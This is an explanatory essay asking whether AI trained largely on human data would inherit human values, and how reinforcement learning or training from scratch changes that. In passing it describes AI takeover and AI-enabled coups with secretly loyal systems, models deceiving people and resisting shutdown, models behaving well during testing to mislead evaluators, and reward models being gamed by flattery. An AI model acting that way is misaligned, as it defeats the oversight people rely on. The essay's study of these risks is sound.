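# Would AI still share human values if it were not built from language models?

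## Background: two ways to lose control of the future, and where an AI's goals come from

If an AI system seized power from the people who built it, what happened next would depend on its goals. Researchers disagree about whether those goals would resemble human ones, and how much that depends on how the system was built. One partly reassuring view, the inheritance argument, is that an AI trained on human data will at least partly take on human values, even if alignment (the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) fails. This argument has an obvious basis for today's leading systems, which are mostly language models and learn first from text that people wrote. It lacks that basis for a machine that learned everything it knows without human examples.

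### AI takeover and human autocracy

AI takeover means AI systems seizing decisive power against the wishes of the people who built them. The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual case for taking it seriously in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). In this literature, power is whatever helps many different agents reach many different ends, such as money or control over energy and computing. Some AI systems will probably be goal-driven, meaning that they choose actions because they promote some goal. The purest case is a consequentialist agent, which picks actions by searching for those that achieve its goals. Since power helps with almost any goal, many goal-driven systems would have a reason to acquire it. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, but thinks the possibility deserves analysis.

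Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose out if it happened: domination (AI systems hold illegitimate control over people), incapacitation (people can no longer secure food, shelter and a decent life) and disenfranchisement (people have no influence over the direction of civilisation). One can occur without the others. For example, if AI systems kept everyone in comfort but made every large decision themselves, people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Disenfranchisement is why an AI's values matter so much, because the long-run future would then follow from whatever the systems in charge cared about.

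Human autocracy here means one person or a small group holding lasting, near-total power with the help of AI. Past dictators needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could end that dependence. A head of state could staff an army with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build in secret loyalties that outside testers would miss, or keep the strongest systems for private use in planning, hacking and weapons design. Dictators die, as Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but a government run by AI could keep applying a dead ruler's values. Hadshar also cautions that a successful coup in one country would still be far from a few people making all the important decisions.

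The boundary between the two outcomes can blur. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the Forethought report, one commenter imagines AI systems that are almost certain to prevail and meanwhile find it convenient to work through a human ruler who believes the power is real. By the definitions above, this is an AI takeover with a figurehead. Humans could also lose control without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could replace human labour and thought bit by bit until voting and consumer choice no longer gave people control over the economy and the state. The AI systems' values matter in this case too.

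People compare AI takeover with human autocracy because attention and money for prevention are limited. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Whether that is too little depends partly on which outcome would be worse. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), leans towards thinking human takeover would be. Any such comparison requires conditioning on takeover, which means judging an AI's or a person's values given that they seized power, which is itself evidence about those values.

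### The training of a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers. Nobody writes goals into the weights by hand. If a model has goals, they come out of training, so the place to look for human influence is the material that goes in at each stage. One medical question can serve as the example throughout. A patient is always thirsty, passes a great deal of urine and has lost weight. Which test should the doctor order first? (A blood glucose test, because the likely cause is diabetes.)

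Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p(actual next token | preceding text), a penalty that is larger when the model gave the actual next token less probability. Textbooks, lecture notes and patients' forum posts contain passages where mentions of thirst and weight loss are followed by "glucose" or "diabetes", and a model cannot predict those passages well without learning the connection.

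*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data of a fully open model. The pretraining mix had 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from computer code, with mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias making up the rest. This is not a representative sample of human writing, because the team removed spam, adult sites and text in languages other than English, gave extra weight to science and software, and repeated some of the best pages up to seven times. A shorter stage followed with 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, meaning other models had generated or rewritten the text. Companies tend to give less detail. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic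 data.

Pretraining produces a base model, which knows a great deal but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given the question about the thirsty patient, it might name the right test, add four more exam questions in the same style, or continue with a forum reply that recommends cinnamon, because all of these appear in text. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, which a good predictor has to predict too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that a pretrained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased speech.

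Developers usually then train the model on demonstrations, which are questions paired with answers that people wrote to show what a good reply looks like. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is a form of imitative learning, in which a system learns to act by predicting what a person would do and then doing it. After this training, the model answers the patient's question directly, in something like a doctor's voice.

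In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own answer and receives a number called a reward, and the algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into that number. What the model learns depends heavily on where this rule comes from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's preferences. Annotators compare many pairs of answers. For example, answer A might name the glucose test and explain how soon the patient should have it, while answer B only names the test. Developers fit a second model, the reward model r, to these comparisons. They commonly assume that a person prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a wider gap in reward makes the choice more predictable. They then use RL to train the language model to give answers that r scores highly. *Reinforcement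 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, treats this process as inferring a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and differ from person to person.

At this stage, human annotators make a large number of judgments about which answer is better, and these can reflect only what the annotators notice. An annotator without medical training may well pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that flattery and tricks can earn high scores from the reward model too.

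Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks whether the task succeeded. The medical model in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) receives a reward of 1 when its final answer matches the reference answer, 0.1 when it does not, and 0 when it skips the step of reasoning before it answers. A correct answer such as "blood glucose" would earn the full point almost regardless of how the model reached it. People still write the questions and the answer key. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes using 27,000 medical exam questions, scored by exact match, and having medical experts review and correct doubtful labels in the training data. The reasoning need not come from people at this stage. *Med-RLVR* (2025) reports that a small base model began to reason through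 multiple-choice medical questions without having been trained on worked examples.

Human text also influences the trained model through a penalty in the HuatuoGPT-o1 reward, β × KL(current model ‖ starting model). KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those it had when RL began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Because the starting model came out of pretraining and fine-tuning, the penalty keeps the trained model near what it learned there, unless the developer sets β close to zero.

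The mix of these kinds of training varies from one model to the next. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers chose RLVR over RLHF because every task in the training set had an automatic check, so they did not need a reward model whose errors could mislead the training. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, found that since January 2025 improvements in ability had come increasingly from post-training (everything after pretraining) and from extra computation during use. A current model may therefore have been trained on trillions of tokens of human writing but rather little on direct human approval.

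### Learning without human examples

RL from scratch skips pretraining and starts from a random network, with no human examples. A program learning chess this way at first makes legal moves at random. It plays against itself, and at the end of each game the reward function returns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The algorithm then makes the winning side's moves a little more likely, so the program faces a slightly stronger opponent in the next game. This repeats for millions of games. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play through a more elaborate version of this loop. People supplied the rules of chess, the learning algorithm and the scoring, but no grandmaster games or text about why people play. The label "zero" can mislead, though. Ettinger and colleagues call one of their models RL-Zero, but it starts from their base model, which was pretrained on the whole text collection.

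A reward function is also different from a goal. The reward function acts on a system during training, whereas a goal, if the system has one, guides its choices afterwards. Different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. For example, a medical model that scores 1 on every question might be aiming at patients' health, at true answers, or at whatever the answer key contains, and we couldn't tell which from its scores alone.

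A paradigm is a broad way of building AI, identified by where its abilities and goals come from. Pretrained language models count as one paradigm even when developers add a lot of RLVR, because the RL starts from abilities that came from text. The chess program belongs to another. Other candidates include agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and use it to plan, and brain-like AGI, the researcher Steven Byrnes's term for a future general AI that uses the brain's learning algorithms but need not have human drives. The inheritance argument was made with language models in mind, so it has little bearing on the long-run future if a different paradigm is the first to produce transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

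### Four meanings of "sharing human values"

Much of the disagreement about inherited values arises because "sharing human values" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

An AI could have human concepts, meaning it sorts the world into the categories people use, such as pain, promises, fairness and consent. Predicting human text well seems to require many of these. But an AI could understand a concept without valuing it, as a swindler understands honesty. Davidson argues that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both people and AI systems pick up, and concludes that AI will care about things people can understand. That may be right, since a system can only aim at what it can represent, but a goal people can understand can still be terrible.

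Or it could show approved behaviour, acting in ways that people endorse when they see them. RLHF trains for this directly, and developers can test for it. The medical model that kindly explains the glucose test meets this standard, whatever the reason for its kindness. Even Davidson, who thinks highly of how current models behave, writes that RLHF rewards them for *appearing* nice and helpful. Behaviour that depended on approval would be the least secure of the four after a takeover, because the people whose approval had mattered could no longer enforce it.

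An AI with human wants would go further and pursue, for their own sake, some of the things people pursue. Davidson gives happiness, games, love, pleasure and friendship as examples, and notes that some people want awful things. People also want revenge and domination, so a close match to human wants would not guarantee a good outcome. The match could also be partial, and an AI might care about pleasure but not friendship.

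Reflective values, the last kind, are what people would want after long reflection, with more knowledge and more time to argue. These can differ sharply from what people want now. Hadshar asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. An AI that had copied exactly what the Romans wanted would have kept slavery. Reflective values are the hardest of the four to check for in an AI, because people have not yet done that reflection.

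The same distinctions apply to a human autocrat, who would certainly have human concepts and wants but might behave in ways nearly everyone condemns and never reconsider. For an AI, the inheritance argument offers little reassurance about a takeover unless it holds at least for human wants, but researchers can readily observe little in a language model beyond its concepts and behaviour.

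## The argument that training on human data passes on human values

The inheritance argument can be read as a reply to *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals and metamorals (roughly, the standards people use when they revise their morals). Someone can accept this and still be hopeful if training on human data provides that inheritance.

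### Why inheritance might be necessary

Yudkowsky was happy to imagine an unfamiliar future, with strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. But he argued that valuable things come about because some agent values them and acts to create them. A machine that wanted only paperclips, the stock example in this literature of a worthless goal, would choose whichever action led to the most paperclips. Greater intelligence would not make it see this as a mistake, because it would have no other standard to judge by.

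Yudkowsky thought that getting human values almost right could be as bad as getting them completely wrong. A mind with almost all human values except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might know exactly which feelings people enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Yudkowsky did not expect a mind to develop boredom just because it was intelligent. He argued that most goal-driven systems would explore only as long as exploring helped them achieve their goals, and then repeat the best option they had found.

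In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal reason to believe this, and the closest he finds is an idea called extremal Goodhart. Let V(x) be how good a possible world x is by human standards, and U(x) how much the AI wants it. U and V may rank the options almost identically in situations people know. But a very powerful AI picks the x with the highest U from a far larger set, where U and V may no longer be correlated. If they aren't correlated at all, we can't infer anything about V from the fact that a world maximises U, so we should expect that world to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. For example, laughter tracks happiness fairly well at a dinner party, but the arrangement of matter that produces the most laughter is probably a very large number of loudspeakers playing recordings of it.

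Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter, because someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument also sets no minimum for how large a difference in values has to be, so it could condemn many people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a machine that supplied the feelings without the reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures are close to worthless. Classical utilitarians (who want as much happiness as possible) and negative utilitarians (who mainly want to prevent suffering) agree about most everyday choices, but they would do very different things if they controlled a galaxy. A human autocrat with unlimited power could therefore fail the same test.

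Some values also avoid this problem. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), gives the example of "nice" values, which put at least some weight on how things go by the standards of others. An AI that mostly wanted something odd but was nice in this sense might leave people with a lot, although Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that niceness is itself a narrow target. The inheritance argument supports only partial inheritance, so how reassuring it is depends on which human values AI inherits and on how fragile value is.

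### The argument in four premises

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, if any, people should be willing to hand the world to. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He observed that many people expect to be happy with whatever their AI descendants choose to do, and suspected that they were thinking of AI as a kind of child. He argued that comparing AI to the corporations people create would be just as accurate, and that an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit.

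Christiano considered neither comparison remotely accurate, but the corporation is a useful test case for the inheritance argument. Its staff are people with human concepts and its records are in human language, yet it can pursue something that hardly anyone involved would want for its own sake.

He did think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His main example, which he admitted was implausible, is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation and that its creators test for kindness before they hand over control. The argument for it is that it arose through much the same kind of process as humanity did, without any use of human text.

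Matthew Barnett quoted the PepsiCo passage in a 2024 essay on the moral value of unaligned AI, and disagreed with it. His sympathy for unaligned AI did not come from thinking about children, he wrote, but from thinking about the systems people are likely to build even if they fall short on alignment. His reasoning, divided into steps, is the inheritance argument:

1. Developers will train transformative AI largely on human data.
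2. Such training gives an AI human concepts of what is valuable.
3. Those concepts shape what the AI wants.
4. Their influence survives further training, the AI's own reflection and the failure of alignment.

If all four hold, an AI that took over would still want at least some of what people want.

Barnett expects an unaligned AI's preferences to be similar, but not identical, to those implicit in its training data. Human data contain many ideas about what has value, and he presumes that these will play a large role in forming the AI's preferences. Since aligned and unaligned systems would probably have similar pretraining, he sees no clear reason to expect the unaligned ones to be more alien in the ways that matter morally. He concedes that an AI could pick up human concepts without human preferences. He doubts that misaligned goals will be as perverse as maximising paperclips, "assuming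 these AIs are pretrained largely on human data". That condition is premise 1, and he repeats it later in the essay.

Barnett asked whether a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being regardless of whose it is, has a reason to value work on alignment. He found the answer unclear, partly because human wants are not very utilitarian to begin with. For instance, most people like to leave wild places alone, while a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of contented minds. He was not trying to show that an AI takeover would go well for people, and he thought the case for alignment was much stronger from the standpoint of people alive today, since an AI that shared human preferences would probably try to keep them alive.

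Barnett's essay also gives a separate reason for optimism that doesn't depend on human data. An AI with an arbitrary goal might be conscious and take satisfaction in reaching it, much as a person can take satisfaction in owning a luxury watch. A utilitarian would count that satisfaction as valuable even if no one else cared about the goal. This argument would not reassure someone who hoped the future would contain friendship or music.

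The premises correspond to different meanings of sharing human values. If premise 2 is true, the system gains human concepts, and if premise 3 is true, it gains human wants. For premise 4 to hold, the system must keep those wants through everything that happens to it afterwards. None of the premises is about whether the system behaves in ways people approve of.

### From human concepts to human wants

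Premise 2 is the least controversial for language models, which need human concepts to predict human text. Carlsmith adds that researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise, but cautions that this evidence is subject to strong selection effects. Premise 3, that the concepts shape what the AI wants, is much harder to establish.

Carlsmith supports this argument by pointing to the order in which a language model learns things. During pretraining, before it receives any rewards, the model must learn roughly what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Later training that rewards honest answers can then attach the model's behaviour to its existing concept of honesty. Natural selection could not work this way with humans. It selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives.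 Early humans had no concept of this, so they could not want it. Instead, they acquired drives that happened to go along with it, such as a liking for sex and rich food. Once people had condoms and ice cream, the same drives led them away from fitness.

This comparison matters because Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely heavily on evolution to argue that training will produce strange goals. Carlsmith replies that AI developers have one route to a better outcome that evolution never had, but this does not show that training will take that route.

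The early arrival of human concepts also supports less than Barnett needs. When Carlsmith calls a motivation human-like, he means that human concepts structure it, and he notes that a paperclip maximiser would qualify if it wanted paperclips as people understand them. Premise 3 can therefore mean either that people will be able to understand an AI's goals or that they will share them. Only the second meaning is reassuring about a takeover, and the early arrival of human concepts mainly supports the first.

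The standard objection to premise 3, often put as "the genie knows but doesn't care", is that an AI could understand human values without sharing them, like the swindler who understands honesty without valuing it. The objection is stronger for language models, because a base model can continue texts by writers who want incompatible things, such as a sermon and a ransom note. It is hard to say which of these wants, if any, belong to the model, and later training has to make some of them more prominent.

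Barnett and Carlsmith both accept the distinction, but they reply that a system's goals are more likely to be formed from concepts it already uses all the time than from ones it would have to invent. This seems right, but a language model's concepts also include "high score", "task finished" and "what the examiner wants to hear", and rewards may fit these at least as well as they fit honesty or kindness.

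Carlsmith also cites as evidence that fairly basic training on human feedback has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations outside the training data. He argues that people who saw alarming episodes, such as the early Bing chatbot known as Sydney, as evidence that alignment is hard should also consider how few such episodes there have been. Writing in November 2025, he had seen models deceive people and resist being shut down, but mostly for reasons that people can understand, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He had not seen a model reason that it was an alien with alien aims and should therefore take over.

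That is some evidence against the most extreme view of AI minds as alien. It is weaker evidence that AIs want what humans want, since different goals can produce the same approved behaviour. Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that fully understanding current models would reveal strange motivations, and that the strangeness will persist in more powerful models.

### Alien drives and the problem of reflection

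Yudkowsky and Soares set out the opposing view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that humanity will by default lose control of any superhuman AI it builds, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticise the book, consider it the closest thing to a canonical argument for AI doom. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of its central argument, current methods leave an AI with a complex set of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training. On this account, the world that such an AI would most like is basically worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

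The online supplement *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* gives examples of how alien current models are. Conversations between several language models drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models rate as delightful. Model outputs include first-person reports of hunger pangs and of a holiday with an ex-wife in the early 2010s.

The shared taste for bad prose suggests that training produced a standard of quality that people would reject. The ex-wife example looks more like misplaced imitation, since millions of people have written about holidays and former spouses and the model reproduced the pattern without having had those experiences. It shows that human data can strongly influence a model that is still unlike a person. This is a problem for the stronger reading of premise 3, but it is hardly evidence that human text has no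 effect on a model.

Yudkowsky has also changed his emphasis since 2009. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the book focuses less on the fragility of value because he does not expect current technology to get that close to human values. He thinks the likelier failure is an AI whose goals look roughly right on the training examples but are best satisfied by something quite different. This directly challenges premise 4, because human concepts might shape an AI's goals in training and still not determine what it pursues once it has far more power and many more options.

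Reflection could move an AI's values further from human ones. Soares expects early AI minds to be messy collections of parts with no single clear goal, so what they finally pursue will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that experience corrects a system's false beliefs but not its goals. A system that wrongly believes a bridge will hold soon finds out, but a system with a slightly odd idea of happiness can become more consistent without getting any closer to the human idea.

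Carlsmith replies that much of this is true of people too. Human minds are also untidy, people also revise their values by working through conflicts between them, and nobody has shown that everyone would arrive at the same values. Carlsmith grants that people start out much closer to each other than to an AI, but it is unknown how close two starting points must be for reflection to lead to the same values. If even people who start with similar values would diverge on reflection, a human autocrat's values are less safe than they look. If reflection instead makes values converge, an AI that started with enough human concepts might converge with people as well. Carlsmith also doubts that the characters current models present are very far from the human range.

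### Why safety without human-like motives does not settle the matter

Carlsmith's main answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that an AI can be safe even if its motives are alien. He distinguishes a sovereign AI, which people would trust to reshape the whole future without correction, from a corrigible one, which may have imperfect values but follows instructions and does not go rogue. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a sovereign AI's long-term goals would have to be almost exactly right, but he thinks developers should try to build the corrigible kind.

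A corrigible AI mainly needs to refuse certain actions. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest sentence possible. An AI could rule out resisting shutdown or seizing power in a similar way, and such a rule may tolerate some error. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI is safe as long as the two concepts still agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make but still recognise most new pictures of cats.

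Carlsmith acknowledges that this could fail. An AI with an ambitious long-term goal might find a way to gain power that its rules did not cover, or the goal might outweigh the rules. It might also behave well during testing to mislead the testers. He regards superintelligent systems with alien motives as extremely dangerous even if corrigibility works for weaker ones.

His answer concerns whether a takeover happens, while the inheritance argument concerns how good the world would be after one. If p is the probability of an AI takeover, G the value of the future without one, and T the value of the future with one, then the expected value of the future is (1 − p)G + pT. Reliable refusal to seize power lowers p, while inherited human wants raise T. A developer could halve p with AI systems whose goals were entirely alien, but this would not raise T.

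The difference between an AI's refusal to seize power and its long-term goals is clearer if we assume it has already taken over. In that case, its refusal was absent, too weak or too narrow, and we can no longer count on it. The AI's long-term goal then shapes the future, and Carlsmith grants, at least for argument's sake, that small errors in that goal can be ruinous. Even an AI with perfect values would have a reason to take over, by the usual argument that power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith counts this as going rogue even though the results might be excellent.

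An AI that reliably follows instructions is less likely to take over on its own, but a person who wants to seize power could rely on it for help. Making AI reliable in this way may therefore shift some of the danger from AI takeover to human autocracy, unless the AI also refuses to help with a coup.

### What fails when the paradigm changes

Premise 1 is a forecast about engineering, and a change in how AI is trained could make it false. If the first transformative AI learned mainly by acting in simulated worlds and collecting reward, developers would not have trained it largely on human data, so Barnett's condition would not hold.

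Premise 2 would also lose its support, because a system that learned by RL from scratch would have no human text to predict. It would need concepts of whatever affected its reward, and these might include obstacles and rivals but not promises or grief. Some researchers think any capable mind would arrive at some human concepts, so this system could too, but that is a separate argument that doesn't rely on human text.

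Premise 3 would also lose its best support, because Carlsmith's contrast with evolution depends on the system learning the concepts before its drives form. In RL from scratch, the system's drives, if it has any, start to form when it has no concept of honesty. This puts it in much the same position as early humans, who could not aim at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. The good behaviour of current chatbots would not support the premise either, since all of them were first trained on human text.

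Such a system might later read everything people have written, perhaps to deal with people more effectively. It would then know many human concepts, but it would have learned them as facts about another species. It could understand human values without adopting them, just as biologists understand genetic fitness but few try to have as many descendants as possible.

Premise 4 could still be true, but it would be irrelevant because there would be no inherited wants to preserve. Barnett's point about conscious satisfaction would still hold, as would Carlsmith's case for corrigibility, at least in outline. Neither gives a reason to think that the system would want what people want.

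Many designs fall between these cases. Developers might pretrain a system briefly on human text and then train it for far longer by trial and error, or train it on video in which people appear but rarely explain themselves. Premise 1 is then true to some degree, and the strength of the argument depends on how much human data the system was trained on, when it was used, and how much of its influence remained after later training.

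## How much human text shapes a language model's goals, and what reinforcement learning changes

Language models already combine human text with trial and error, and developers can change the proportions without changing the product's name. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes how a careful researcher could miss such a change. In its example, the researcher correctly concludes that systems trained in a certain way are safe, and relies on that conclusion while improving them. One improvement removes both an awkward limitation and a property that the safety argument depended on, but the researcher still thinks of the result as a language model with a small tweak. One commenter objected that the term "language model" was already too vague, because it was unclear how much fine-tuning or RL a system could go through and still count as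 one.

The inheritance argument is open to the same mistake. It depends on how much of a system's behavior, and of its desires if it has any, still comes from human text, and we cannot tell that just from the system being called a "language model".

### Imitation and the search for outcomes

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes points out that an AI could not found a company and run it well for years by choosing actions at random. He thinks only two explanations for such skilled behaviour work in practice. The AI may have learned to predict what a skilled person would do in each situation, and then do it. Or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, as a consequentialist agent does.

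A system that copies people picks up their ordinary scruples along with their skills, because most of them have scruples. A system that searches for ways to produce an outcome has none unless someone builds them in. Byrnes gives the example of an AI whose objective is to make a person happy. A strong enough search would look for whatever makes that outcome most probable, and drugging the person by force might score very well.

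In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explains why pretraining counts as imitation. When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. This turns an observation directly into a behaviour, without the model having to want anything. Human brains can't learn this way. Hearing a sentence leads the brain to predict sounds, while speaking it requires commands to the larynx, and there is no simple translation between them. People imitate each other because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing an admired friend do it, or lose interest after seeing a despised rival do it.

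According to Byrnes, a model that imitates human behaviour also acquires the human-like desires and habits that underlie it. This supports premise 3, that human concepts shape what the AI wants, more strongly than Carlsmith's point about the order of learning does. If Byrnes is right, a pretrained model starts with both a concept of honesty and a tendency to act honestly where people usually do. It is less clear whether a system has a desire just because it reproduces the behaviour of someone who has it.

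Byrnes also cautions that a model may extend human behaviour to new situations in ways no person would, and that its training data differ from ordinary human conduct because they include a lot of fiction and raw data. He still thinks imitation is the right starting point for explaining what current language models can do.

### Counting the contribution of pretraining

Byrnes attributes 99% of a current model's competent behaviour to imitation. He supports this with an example he calls somewhat made up, in which a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. The table shows his guesses for the probability of a correct proof after each stage, and the gain in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

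| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 47 |
| RLHF | 1% | 1 |
| RLVR | 30% | about 1.5 |

Each gain is log₁₀(chance after ÷ chance before). Pretraining supplies 47 of the total gain of about 49.5, or 95%. That is a little under Byrnes's 99%, but it supports his main point that pretraining produces most of the gain before RL begins.

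The result depends heavily on the starting point. A random network prints gibberish, so writing readable English is already an enormous improvement. If we start instead from a system that writes fluent mathematical prose and happens to produce a correct proof once in a million attempts, pretraining accounts for only 3 of 5.5 orders of magnitude, or about 55%, while RLHF supplies 18% and RLVR 27%. On these numbers, 44 of pretraining's original 47 orders of magnitude came from learning to write fluent text. The length of the proof also matters, since a proof twice as long might start at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would raise pretraining's share to nearly 98% without any change in the training.

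The random starting point is reasonable for explaining where the ability to write proofs came from. Neither starting point is very informative about values, because a small change in probability can change which of two fluent behaviours a model prefers. Suppose a pretrained model is equally likely to admit that its program failed a test and to claim falsely that it passed. Training that makes it lie every time only doubles the probability of the lie, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude. That is tiny compared with 47, but it is enough to make an assistant dishonest.

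Byrnes also argues from how developers use computing power. RLHF uses far less of it than pretraining. RLVR uses more, but as he understands it, most of this goes on generating long attempts, with relatively few updates to the weights. Tice, Radmard and colleagues likewise write in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that pretraining typically accounts for most of a modern model's computing and data, citing technical reports from 2025. Neither source gives a figure for RL's share in the strongest models of 2026. That share has probably grown, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains in ability were coming increasingly from post-training. Byrnes expects his rule of thumb to fail if RLVR grows enough. But even an exact share of computing would be as poor a guide to goals as orders of magnitude are, because a small amount of training can decide between behaviours that the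 model already has.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects them

If RL mostly selects among patterns from pretraining, as Byrnes suggests, a base model should sometimes solve problems that its RL-trained version solves reliably. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

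*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On several mathematics benchmarks, it counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The RLVR models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds.

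A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After RLVR, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the RLVR model's average success rate is 45%, compared with 5% for the base model. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the RLVR model can solve only the first. RLVR has made the model far more useful but narrowed what it can do.

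The main objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once in several hundred attempts than in one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, RLVR improved results at every k.

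*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports a further objection, that base models have an advantage only in specialised fields where they were already well trained, and that RLVR can greatly extend reasoning elsewhere. But the paper concludes, more in line with Yue and colleagues, that the RLVR recipe of the time mainly preserved the range of solutions the base model could reach. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites later evidence, consistent with this, that RLVR may work less by adding knowledge than by activating or rearranging abilities the base model already has.

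These results describe the training recipes that researchers tested, and more RL could take a model further. Calling an ability "already there" also makes sense only with a limit on the number of attempts. A language model typically gives every possible string of text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts it could produce any proof.

Even if RL only selects among traits a model learned from human writing, that would not be enough to support the inheritance argument, because RL could select greed and cruelty.

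Some evidence also suggests that post-training makes models less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how well models predict human behaviour, scoring them by the probability they give to what people did. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average gap, on the paper's measure, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, and it had grown over successive generations of the Qwen models. The post-trained models' values need not be worse, since an assistant that was more patient than most people would also predict them badly if it expected them to be as patient as it is.

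### Changing the text a model learns from

To test whether training text shapes a model's conduct, Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile non-human minds. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

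The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

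| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that pretraining text affects how a model acts, at least in its answers to test questions. But the direction of the effect fits poorly with the inheritance argument, because ordinary human writing about AI made the models choose worse, and the text that helped most came from other language models. Training on human data may pass on people's stories about machines as well as their values.

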